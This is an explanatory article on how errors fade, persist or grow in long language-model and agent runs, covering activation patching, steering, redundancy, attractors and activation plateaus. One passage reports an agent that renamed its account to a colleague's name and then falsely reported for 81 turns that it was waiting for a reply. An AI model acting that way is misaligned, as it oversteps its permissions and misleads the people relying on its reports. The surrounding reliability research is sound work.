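# Error correction in long language-model runs and the predictability of AI agents

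## How a long model run works and how researchers disturb it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Programs such as chatbots and coding assistants run the model repeatedly, adding one piece each time, so a single request can take many thousands of steps. If the program also lets the model run commands, search the web or edit files, the combination is called an agent. The complete sequence of text, tool calls and results, from the starting prompt to the end, is called a run, or rollout.

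Agent runs are often long. In the benchmark runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the average length was 10 steps on BixBench (scientific data analysis), 28 on SWE-bench (software repair) and 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work), and the longest runs reached 200 steps. Runs in real use can be much longer. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone-app business and made 1,129 tool calls.

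Suppose such an agent makes a small error at step 50 of 1,000, such as misreading a date or dropping a minus sign. The resulting deviation may fade, persist or grow. If deviations usually fade, someone who knows the task can predict much about step 1,000 without knowing what happened at step 50. If they grow, as the common claim that errors compound exponentially implies, forecasts of a long run are of little use. The outcome depends partly on where the deviation is located, and explaining why requires describing how the model generates text.

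### One token at a time

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A forward pass runs the tokens so far through the network once and produces probabilities for the next token.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the parts of that trip. The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers; Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the number between 6 and about 100. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each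 adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. For token $i$ and layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell}, \dots, x_i^{\ell}),$$

where $f^{\ell}$ stands for everything the layer adds. The numbers in these vectors, and in the layers' intermediate results, are the model's activations. Because the layers only add, a vector that a researcher slips into the stream at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 40, unless some layer in between writes the opposite. The layers in between also respond to it, so their own additions change as well.

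After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

The program then draws one token at random from this distribution (sampling). A low temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and in the limit of zero the program always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). The program adds the token to the end of the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. If two tokens had probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and one of them was drawn, the text doesn't show how close the choice was.

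Later tokens have one other source of information about earlier ones, the keys and values that attention computes from every token's vector in each layer. The layer compares a new token's query, another vector, with the earlier keys, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the new token's stream. The keys and values of old tokens never change, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes internal information as moving through this cache only up through the layers or rightward to later tokens. It can return from a high layer to a low one only through a written token.

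### Reasoning and acting in text

A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to go through the text. The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is its chain of thought, and *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) prints part of one. The small open model Qwen3-1.7B was working on a competition geometry problem and computed an area of 624 for a quadrilateral whose area the problem gives as 288. The next paragraph of the chain opens with "But", states the contradiction and concludes that the coordinates must be wrong, and the paragraph after that opens with "Wait". The run ended with the right answer to the problem, 588.

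An agent's text also contains material from outside the model. The program around the model, called a harness, carries out the model's requests and feeds back the results. In Bolin's example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a file named README.md. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the request. The model first outputs some reasoning and a tool call, the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness executes the command, appends the file's contents (the observation) to the prompt, and runs the model again on the extended prompt. More rounds of reasoning, tool call and observation can follow, hundreds in some cases, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Here the message is that it has added a diagram of the client/server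 architecture.

Something can go wrong in this task at three points. While the model processes the README, a researcher or a chip fault can change an activation. Even when the activations are normal, the sampling step can draw a bad token, so that the model's reasoning connects the client directly to the database although the README puts a server between them. And even when the model's own text is fine, the harness can return a bad observation, such as last week's copy of the file or an error message. Any such change, deliberate or accidental, is a perturbation.

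### How long each disturbance lasts

Activations are gone once the forward pass ends, so altering one can affect later tokens only through the keys and values that the layers compute from it, or by changing which token the program draws.

Vitenko measured the first route separately, using 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that Qwen3-1.7B had written while a program added a vector to the residual stream at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran the model twice over these same tokens, once with the additions and once without, and compared the probability of each token. Directly after an altered paragraph break, the probabilities differed by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else, where the alteration could act only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The additions therefore affected later text almost entirely through the words the model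 had already written. This result covers one small model and one kind of vector, added at about one token in a hundred. Vitenko cites other work in which alterations at every token did add up and made the output incoherent after a few turns.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, altered activations at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at a few tokens after it, and found that this was often enough to change the rest of the response. In one example, the model's first word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further intervention. Once that word is in the text, the model can plausibly continue the refusal from it. The effect is harder to explain in another test, where the same brief intervention changed how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a persistent internal state or the generated text carries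 the effect.

Once a model writes an error, every later forward pass processes it along with the correct text around it, for as long as the harness keeps it in the context. Contexts have a maximum length, and when a Codex conversation passes a threshold, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Compaction could delete an error, or keep a wrong conclusion and delete the evidence against it.

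*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) shows how much the retention rule matters. An older OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted foreign text at a chosen step. With the context clipped to the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion pushed about 36 percent of runs out of their original cluster of similar texts and left them outside it at the end. With the full history, it did so in around 50 percent of runs, and a 1,500-token insertion did so in 75 to 80 percent.

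A false observation is also text in the context, so it lasts as long as a written error does. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compares disturbed runs of scientific agents with matching undisturbed runs. The damage could stay hidden for several turns, until the reasoning drew on the affected information. Unlike a slip in the model's own reasoning, a false observation leaves the true state in the environment, where the agent may find it by checking again.

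When the agent acts on an error, however, it can also change its environment. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have removed the false belief but left the account renamed.

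### Tools for disturbing a run on purpose

To find out which deviations fade, researchers cause them deliberately. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, for example, the output of one layer's feed-forward block with the saved output. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that output carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers' outputs carry that information. The method cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place.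 Pasting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer, while pasting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

Ablation, a cruder method than patching, removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They also say that ablation tends to push the network further from its ordinary states than patching does.

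Activation steering adds a direction $r$ with strength $\alpha$ to an activation $h$ while the model generates text, giving $h' = h + \alpha r$, at one token or many. A common way to compute $r$ is to take the average activation over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that lack it. Any large vector might disturb a model, so the useful comparison is with a random vector of the same length. Vitenko made this comparison at paragraph breaks after which Qwen3-1.7B rarely questioned its own work (8.8 percent of continuations). A single addition of a vector meant to induce doubt raised the share to 35.1 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for a random vector.

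Other directions come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's activations. It expresses each activation as a sum over a large dictionary of learned directions $d_k$,

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

with a constant offset $b$ and under pressure to keep nearly all the coefficients $a_k$ at zero. Researchers then look up the texts on which a given $a_k$ is large and guess what its direction stands for: French text, say, or legal citations. These are candidate features. The guess may be wrong, and the sum does not reproduce the activation exactly. They still make finer targets than whole layers, and Heimersheim and Nanda list them among the things one can patch.

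All of this requires access to the network's internals, whereas corrupting a prefix requires only the text. The researcher stops a run partway, changes something the model has written, such as a number or a line of argument, and lets the model continue from the altered version. If someone had changed 624 to 288 in Vitenko's geometry example, the contradiction that triggered the check would have disappeared, and the model might have kept the wrong coordinates. A planted error may also differ from a natural one, since it can be something the model would almost never write.

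Researchers who study agents extend the method to what the agent observes. The test harness in *When Tools Fail* (2026) intercepts a particular tool call and returns a prepared response, which is either an explicit error such as HTTP 404 or well-formed output with the wrong contents. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the view from two actions earlier while leaving the simulated household itself unchanged. *AgentPerturb* (2026) combines three types of corruption with four places where it can enter, and across its two benchmarks, where the corruption entered mattered more than its type.

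Each of these experiments needs an undisturbed run for comparison, but sampling can make even undisturbed runs differ from each other. In Kaplanski's loops, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, and Kaplanski subtracts that rate. Xiao and colleagues instead used greedy decoding and started two continuations from the same state. The continuations differed only in whether the harness gave the agent a fresh look at the household. When a run ends well despite a perturbation, even this comparison leaves open whether the model repaired the damage or the result never depended on the part that was wrong.

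## What counts as error correction

A machine with a broken part often still produces the right output, so engineers who build reliable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Suppose an agent is drawing a diagram from README.md, and its harness gives it last week's copy. The stale file is a fault, the outdated component in the agent's reasoning is an error, and the wrong diagram the user receives is a failure.

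What counts as a failure depends on the specification, and a correct final answer may not be enough to meet it. Wang and colleagues contrast a malformed tool call, which can be a recoverable error, with an unauthorised disclosure, which is a safety failure regardless of the final answer.

Many errors never lead to a failure, for which Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may contain redundancy, possibly by accident, since it is hard to build a system without any. It may also never need the erroneous part of its state, or may overwrite that part before using it. In both cases, the system can avoid failure without detecting the error. For language models, a finer division of these possibilities is useful.

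### Five ways a run can survive an error

Suppose a shop receives 3 crates of 14 bottles and sells 20, and a model has to work out how many are left. It writes that the delivery came to 42. A researcher changes the 42 to 46 and lets the model continue. If the model uses the wrong number, it gets 26 instead of 22.

If the question is only whether the shop can fill an order for 10 bottles, the answer is yes in both cases. The result is insensitive to the change, and the model has corrected nothing. A researcher can check for insensitivity by carrying the wrong value forward by hand and seeing whether the outcome changes. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in models' solutions to math word problems and verified by hand that each would have led to a wrong answer.

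The run has redundancy if the correct 42 also appears somewhere else, such as in a delivery note quoted in the question, and the model reads it there in later steps. Corrupting every copy at once should then produce the wrong answer. Yee and colleagues ran a test close to this one on GPT-4. The model recovered most often when they altered a number that the text had already given correctly, and least often when they altered a newly calculated number in two places. Altering the number twice also adds evidence for the wrong value, so the loss of a spare copy doesn't explain the whole difference.

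Without a second copy of 42, the model can still write 3 × 14 − 20 = 22 without correcting or mentioning the 46, which is called bypass. To distinguish bypass from redundancy, the researcher can also change the crate size in the question from 14 to 15. A model that recalculates then gets 25, while one that reads 42 off the delivery note still gets 22.

In detection followed by repair, the model writes that 46 is wrong, replaces it with 42 and uses 42 from then on. A reader can check all of this in the text. To test whether the stated doubt caused the recovery, a researcher can delete the doubt and let the model continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that when a second model paraphrased the reasoning so far, the original model afterwards expressed less doubt and reached the right answer less often. This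 suggests that stated doubt helps recovery but doesn't establish it, because paraphrasing also changes other features of the style.

Restoring dynamics shrink errors without needing a spare copy or detecting the error. Suppose the model approximates the square root of 2 by Newton's method, in which each guess $x$ gives the next guess $(x + 2/x)/2$. Starting from 1.5, the next two guesses are 1.41667 and 1.41422. If someone changes the 1.5 to 1.6, the next two guesses are 1.42500 and 1.41425. The deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.008 to 0.00004, although no step detects it.

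If a disturbed run keeps getting closer to the undisturbed run from step to step, that is evidence of restoring dynamics. Spare copies respond differently to repeated disturbance, because a damaged copy stays damaged and the next disturbance may hit the last intact one. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors can hide this loss of redundancy until it is fatal.

### The arithmetic of spare copies

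von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same input to three identical machines and taking the majority output. Suppose each machine errs independently with probability $p$. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err or if all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. Five machines would bring it down to 0.0086.

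The component that takes the vote can also fail. If it does so with probability $\varepsilon$, the total error rate is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3),$$

which is 0.037 for $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Von Neumann showed that voting cannot help at all once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/6. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short proof. Voting helps only if the expression above is smaller than $p$ for some $p$ below ½. The two are always equal at $p = ½$, and dividing out that solution leaves the equation

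$$(1-2\varepsilon)p^2 - (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon = 0,$$

which has two distinct real solutions only if $\varepsilon < 1/6$. With five inputs instead of three, Sun's general formula puts the limit at about 0.23.

The corresponding technique for language models is self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent answer. It often reduces errors less than the formula predicts, because the error rate differs between questions. Suppose a model always gets one question in ten wrong and the rest right. Its error rate is 10 percent, and a majority vote over three answers leaves it unchanged. If the model instead errs 60 percent of the time on a sixth of the questions and never on the rest, its average error rate is again 10 percent, but voting raises it to 10.8 percent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this effect backfire. If a question's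 most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

Using different models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Avižienis and colleagues call failures caused by such similar errors common-mode failures.

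Reasoning can make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

### Deviations that shrink

Spare copies do not last through a long process unless something keeps restoring them. Von Neumann's example is a memory component that stores one bit by feeding its output back into its input. If each cycle flips the bit with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that the bit is still right after $s$ cycles is

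$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^s.$$

If each cycle flips a bit with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability that the bit is still correct falls to 0.57 after 100 cycles. The final output is then almost unrelated to the input, which von Neumann calls "irrelevancy". Gács (1986) writes that stored information "must be actively maintained".

To keep errors from accumulating, von Neumann proposed carrying each bit on a large bundle of wires and regularly passing the bundle through a restoring component, which groups the wires in threes and sets each group to its majority value. If a share $\alpha$ of the wires is wrong, the share afterwards is about $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$, so 0.2 becomes 0.104, then 0.030, then 0.003. The wires must be scrambled between rounds to separate those set by the same majority. Otherwise they would all be right or wrong together, and the next vote would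 correct nothing.

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as an agent's running estimate of a cost, a simple model is

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the correct value and fresh noise with variance 1 arrives at every step. Each step multiplies the variance of the old deviation by $a^2$ and adds 1. With $a = 0.9$, a tenth of the deviation disappears at each step, and the variance levels off at $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3, where it stays for ever. With $a = 1$ nothing disappears, and the variance after 1,000 steps is 1,000.

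If the noise has a normal distribution, 95 percent of runs with $a = 0.9$ are within 4.5 of the correct value at step 1,000. With $a = 1$, 95 percent are within 62. At $a = 1.01$, where each step enlarges the existing deviation by one percent, the standard deviation at step 1,000 is about 148,000. Small differences in $a$ near 1 therefore determine whether anyone can forecast the end of the run. Even at $a = 0.9$, runs keep deviating from the correct value, because each step adds new noise as the effect of earlier noise fades.

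### Attractors, basins and Lyapunov exponents

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that apply a rule repeatedly, has general terms for this behaviour. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points whose trajectories approach it. Newton's method for the square root of 2 has two attractors, 1.41421 and −1.41421. All positive guesses are in the basin of the positive root, and all negative guesses are in the basin of the negative root. If a guess of 1.5 is changed to 1.6, it stays in the same basin and the deviation fades. Changing it to −1.5 moves it into the other basin, where later steps converge just as reliably, but to the wrong root.

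The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two trajectories that start very close together separate or converge. If their distance is $\delta_0$ at the start and $\delta_n$ after $n$ steps, the exponent is

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{\delta_n}{\delta_0}$$

for a vanishingly small $\delta_0$. In the model above, with the same noise in both runs, it is $\ln a$: −0.105 for $a = 0.9$, zero for $a = 1$ and about +0.01 for $a = 1.01$. At an exponent of +0.1 per step, a deviation of one millionth grows to size one in about 138 steps.

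These definitions fit transformers only approximately. The limit requires an unlimited number of steps, but a forward pass ends after at most about a hundred layers, and each layer applies a different rule. Farid therefore uses finite-time exponents, which average over the available steps. Over so few steps, an attractor is also hard to distinguish from a metastable state, where trajectories stay for a long time and then leave.

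Generating text can take many more steps, but every token lengthens the context, so the run never returns to an earlier state and only the recent text can recur. When a model gets stuck repeating a sentence, each repetition adds another copy to the context. In the loops that Farid measured in the small model GPT-2, these added copies at first widened the repeated token's lead over the alternatives, and then the lead levelled off. The attractor therefore changed while the run was inside it. Text also cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest edit replaces one token with another.

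### Stability without truth

This mathematics applies whether a system converges on the correct state or a wrong one. In von Neumann's wire bundle, a share of 0.6 wrong wires becomes 0.648, then 0.716, and approaches 1, because the restoring component pushes every bundle towards the nearer extreme. Convergence can also destroy information. Two of the memory components described earlier, one storing a 0 and the other a 1, both drift towards a fifty-fifty state, so the difference between them fades and no error is corrected.

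To measure correction towards the truth, a researcher therefore has to record how often wrong states become right and how often right states become wrong, in addition to the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does this for methods that replace a majority answer after further reasoning or verification. A change from wrong to right is a rescue, and a change from right to wrong is a regression. With 10 rescues and 8 regressions, a method gains only two correct answers, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss the eight regressions.

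### Three hard cases

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) treats a changed answer after a planted mistake as evidence that the model is not ignoring its written reasoning. When a model still reaches the right answer despite a planted arithmetic slip, the result is harder to interpret, because each of the five explanations would account for it. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from every altered chain and focused on whether at least five were right. This guards against lucky answers but does not show how the model reached the right one.

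An explicit repair in the text narrows the choice. Yee and colleagues found evidence that explicit and silent recovery have different causes. When they added 101 rather than 1 to a number, GPT-4 recovered explicitly more often and silently less often, while Claude 3 Opus recovered silently much more often and explicitly slightly less often.

A model can also recover silently by drawing on an answer stored outside the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for restoration errors, in which a model makes a mistake and later corrects it without saying so. The search found evidence of them only on questions that were probably in the model's training data. In those cases the answer would be stored in the model's weights, so editing the reasoning could not remove it.

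A model that writes "wait" and then repeats its error has not repaired it, and may not have detected it either. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), models use the word both when they reconsider a wrong line of reasoning and when they recheck one that is already right. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), about 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed the earlier reasoning. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks. Many of the rechecked results may have been right, so these findings don't show that models fail to repair errors. Measuring repair requires knowing what share of actual errors a model replaces with a correct value and then stops using.

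Agent runs also contain errors that are detected but not repaired. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs. In 31 percent of them, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it from the agent's state or environment. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run that a repair saved.

The remaining case is a model that reliably returns to a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, in substance, in every one of a set of random samples (15 in the experiments). Suppose a researcher plants the correct answer in such a model's reasoning, and the model returns to its usual wrong one. Measured by distance from the undisturbed run, the model has recovered completely, and someone who knew its usual answer could have predicted this, but it has replaced a correct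 answer with a wrong one.

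## Why small changes to a model's activations often fade

A large change to an activation in an early layer often has little effect on the model's prediction. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, towards random directions. The prediction barely changed until the angle reached 40 degrees, by which point the activation had moved by about two thirds of its original length. The later layers may have shrunk the deviation, or the prediction may never have depended on it. One theory of how networks store information predicts that layers shrink some deviations, and which ones.

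### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as the text being in French. In the simplest account, every feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions, and the model presumably represents many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks fit them in with directions that are only nearly at right angles. The evidence for it in language models is indirect and comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, which have found directions that people can interpret.

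Let $f_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $\phi_i$ be its direction, a vector of length 1. The activation is $a = \sum_i f_i \phi_i$. A later layer can look for feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_i \cdot a = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as $\sqrt{k/d}$ for random directions with $k$ features present in $d$ dimensions. With 100 features present in 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is about 0.16.

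Interference of 0.16 rarely causes an error on a single feature, but it causes many when a layer tests for 100,000 of them. If the layer treats every feature with a dot product above 0.5 as present, about 70 absent features will pass by chance. If it then writes them back at full strength, in fresh random directions, the next layer starts with about 170 features and adds nearly 700 false ones, and the layer after that adds more than 13,000. If only 30 features are present at the start instead of 100, the interference is 0.09, and a false feature appears about once in 4,000 layers. The threshold behaves like von Neumann's majority component, which removes a small amount of noise but amplifies a large amount.

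### Computing with overlapping features

Storing overlapping features is easier than computing with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, count a feature as usable if some read-off vector $r_i$ recovers it within a fixed error on every input $x$:

$$|r_i \cdot a(x) - f_i(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

Hänni and colleagues' main example is a layer that computes, for every pair among $m$ features, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which outputs $\max(0, f_i + f_j - 1)$. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set it to respond when at least two of them are present. To check for a given pair, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both features. Some of those neurons also respond to other pairs, but averaging keeps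 this interference small if few features are present at once. The number of neurons needed then grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ instead of $m^2$.

The averages are still slightly wrong. A second layer that combines them takes in these errors and adds its own, so a deep network needs a way to remove them. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers, which let a network of width $d$ emulate logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$ and any depth polynomial in $d$. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also write that accumulating errors limited an earlier construction to a single layer. Their own construction eliminates the error and works at any depth.

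These proofs show that networks with error correction can compute in superposition, but not that training produces such networks. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network trained with the usual squared-error loss learned the naive solution, which computes some features and ignores the others. When the loss was instead the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors on single features more heavily, the network probably computed in superposition. Language models are trained with neither loss, so this result doesn't settle whether they learn to compute in superposition.

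If language models do compute in superposition, their layers should remove interference, which changes many features slightly at once. The layers should still pass on a sufficiently large change along one feature's direction, because it looks like that feature becoming active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call this combination feature-specific error correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

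### Turning an activation and watching the output

The basic experiment starts with a short text. The researcher runs the model on it and saves the residual-stream vector $a$ of the last token after an early layer. The researcher then chooses a direction and keeps only the part $d_\perp$ at right angles to $a$. Turning $a$ towards it by an angle $\alpha$ gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \lVert a \rVert \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}.$$

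The new vector has the same length as the old one. Transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before the attention and feed-forward blocks process them, so a change in length would have little effect for that reason alone. The rescaling cannot undo a change in direction.

The researcher patches $a(\alpha)$ into the model, runs the remaining layers and compares the result with the undisturbed run. One measure of the difference is the distance between the two residual-stream vectors near the last layer. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$, $\sum_v p(v) \ln (p(v)/q(v))$, which is zero when they are identical. Repeating this for many angles gives a curve of difference against angle. If the curve stays low and then rises steeply, the low part is an activation plateau.

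Heimersheim and Mendel ran this experiment on ten-token snippets of web text. For comparison, they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution and found no plateau. They also turned real activations towards other real activations, as a rough substitute for feature directions, and the output changed at smaller angles than with random directions.

Both results fit the theory, but in September 2024 Heimersheim added a note that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference in the second. The post also warns that the plateau result on its own may only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", since activations like the artificial ones never occur in normal use.

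Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, objected more generally in a comment that a model that predicts text correctly has to give similar outputs for similar inputs and different outputs for different ones. If it also represents features as directions, he argued, plateaus and sensitive directions should both appear, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results could arise without superposition, but he still thought they required some kind of error correction, because correct behaviour does not explain how the layers make the model insensitive to small changes.

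### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt for part of the way, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

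Janiak and colleagues then tested two model families, OLMo and Qwen2, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Before training, when the weights are random, the curve was almost straight. An untrained model has the same normalization and softmax as a trained one, so the architecture alone doesn't produce stable regions. Training might still produce them without any noise suppression, because the model learns to make sharper distinctions between contexts. Results were similar in several other families, but not in Google's Gemma.

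A point halfway between two real activations is unusual. If each activation is a sum of 100 features, the midpoint may contain nearly 200, each at half strength, a combination the model would rarely if ever produce by itself. A plateau that extends far towards such a point is therefore weak evidence about the deviations that arise in normal use.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether any sum of features has a plateau. They built synthetic activations from the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. One version replaced each direction in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. A second version also imitated the angles between the directions. They then pushed real, synthetic and random activations towards random targets and recorded how large a push it took to move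 the final-layer vector by 20 units. Real activations withstood the largest push. The synthetic activations that imitated the angles withstood about as large a push as random ones, and the simpler synthetic activations withstood less.

This complicates the theory, because a model that corrects errors around every sparse set of features should also do so around synthetic sets. Two possible explanations are that the autoencoder's directions poorly approximate the model's features, and that real activations contain features only in certain combinations.

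Giglemiani and colleagues also found two problems with how researchers measure plateaus. When they measured distance in the last layer, the curve before the jump was a sloping line, so small changes did have small effects. When they used KL divergence, a flat stretch appeared even if they changed the vector just before the model turned it into token scores, when no layers remained to correct the change. This is partly because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores, so a change one tenth as large gives a divergence one hundredth as large. The 40-degree plateau in GPT-2 was measured with KL divergence, so it may look flatter than the underlying response. The contrast between real and artificial starting points is harder to explain this way, because Heimersheim and Mendel report that it also appears in late-layer distances.

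### Where the flattening happens

*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) moved between two activations in GPT-2 Large, as Janiak and colleagues had done, and recorded the result after every layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

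They then froze parts of the network by holding each part's output at its average over all the steps between the two activations. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, while freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. Either kind of block could have produced plateaus. The feed-forward blocks contain nonlinear functions that can flatten a curve, which is why one reader called the result obvious, but attention contains a softmax, which saturates when one score is much larger than the others.

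Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested whether normalization causes the fading. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed the normalization layers, and the curves were almost identical. However, this version was trained further after the removal, so its feed-forward blocks may have learned to do something that normalization does in the original.

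Saturation remains a good explanation, and it is compatible with the error-correction theory, because a network would suppress noise using neurons that output almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Error correction differs from a general flattening of the response in that the thresholds line up with the model's features.

### A test of feature directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed an experiment to test whether each feature has its own threshold. If so, a change along a single feature direction should break the plateau sooner than an equally large change split between two features, because the split change pushes each feature less.

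They made candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs gives a contrastive direction. They built 33 of these, for ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and concepts such as wealth and tense, and formed 318 pairs of directions that overlapped very little.

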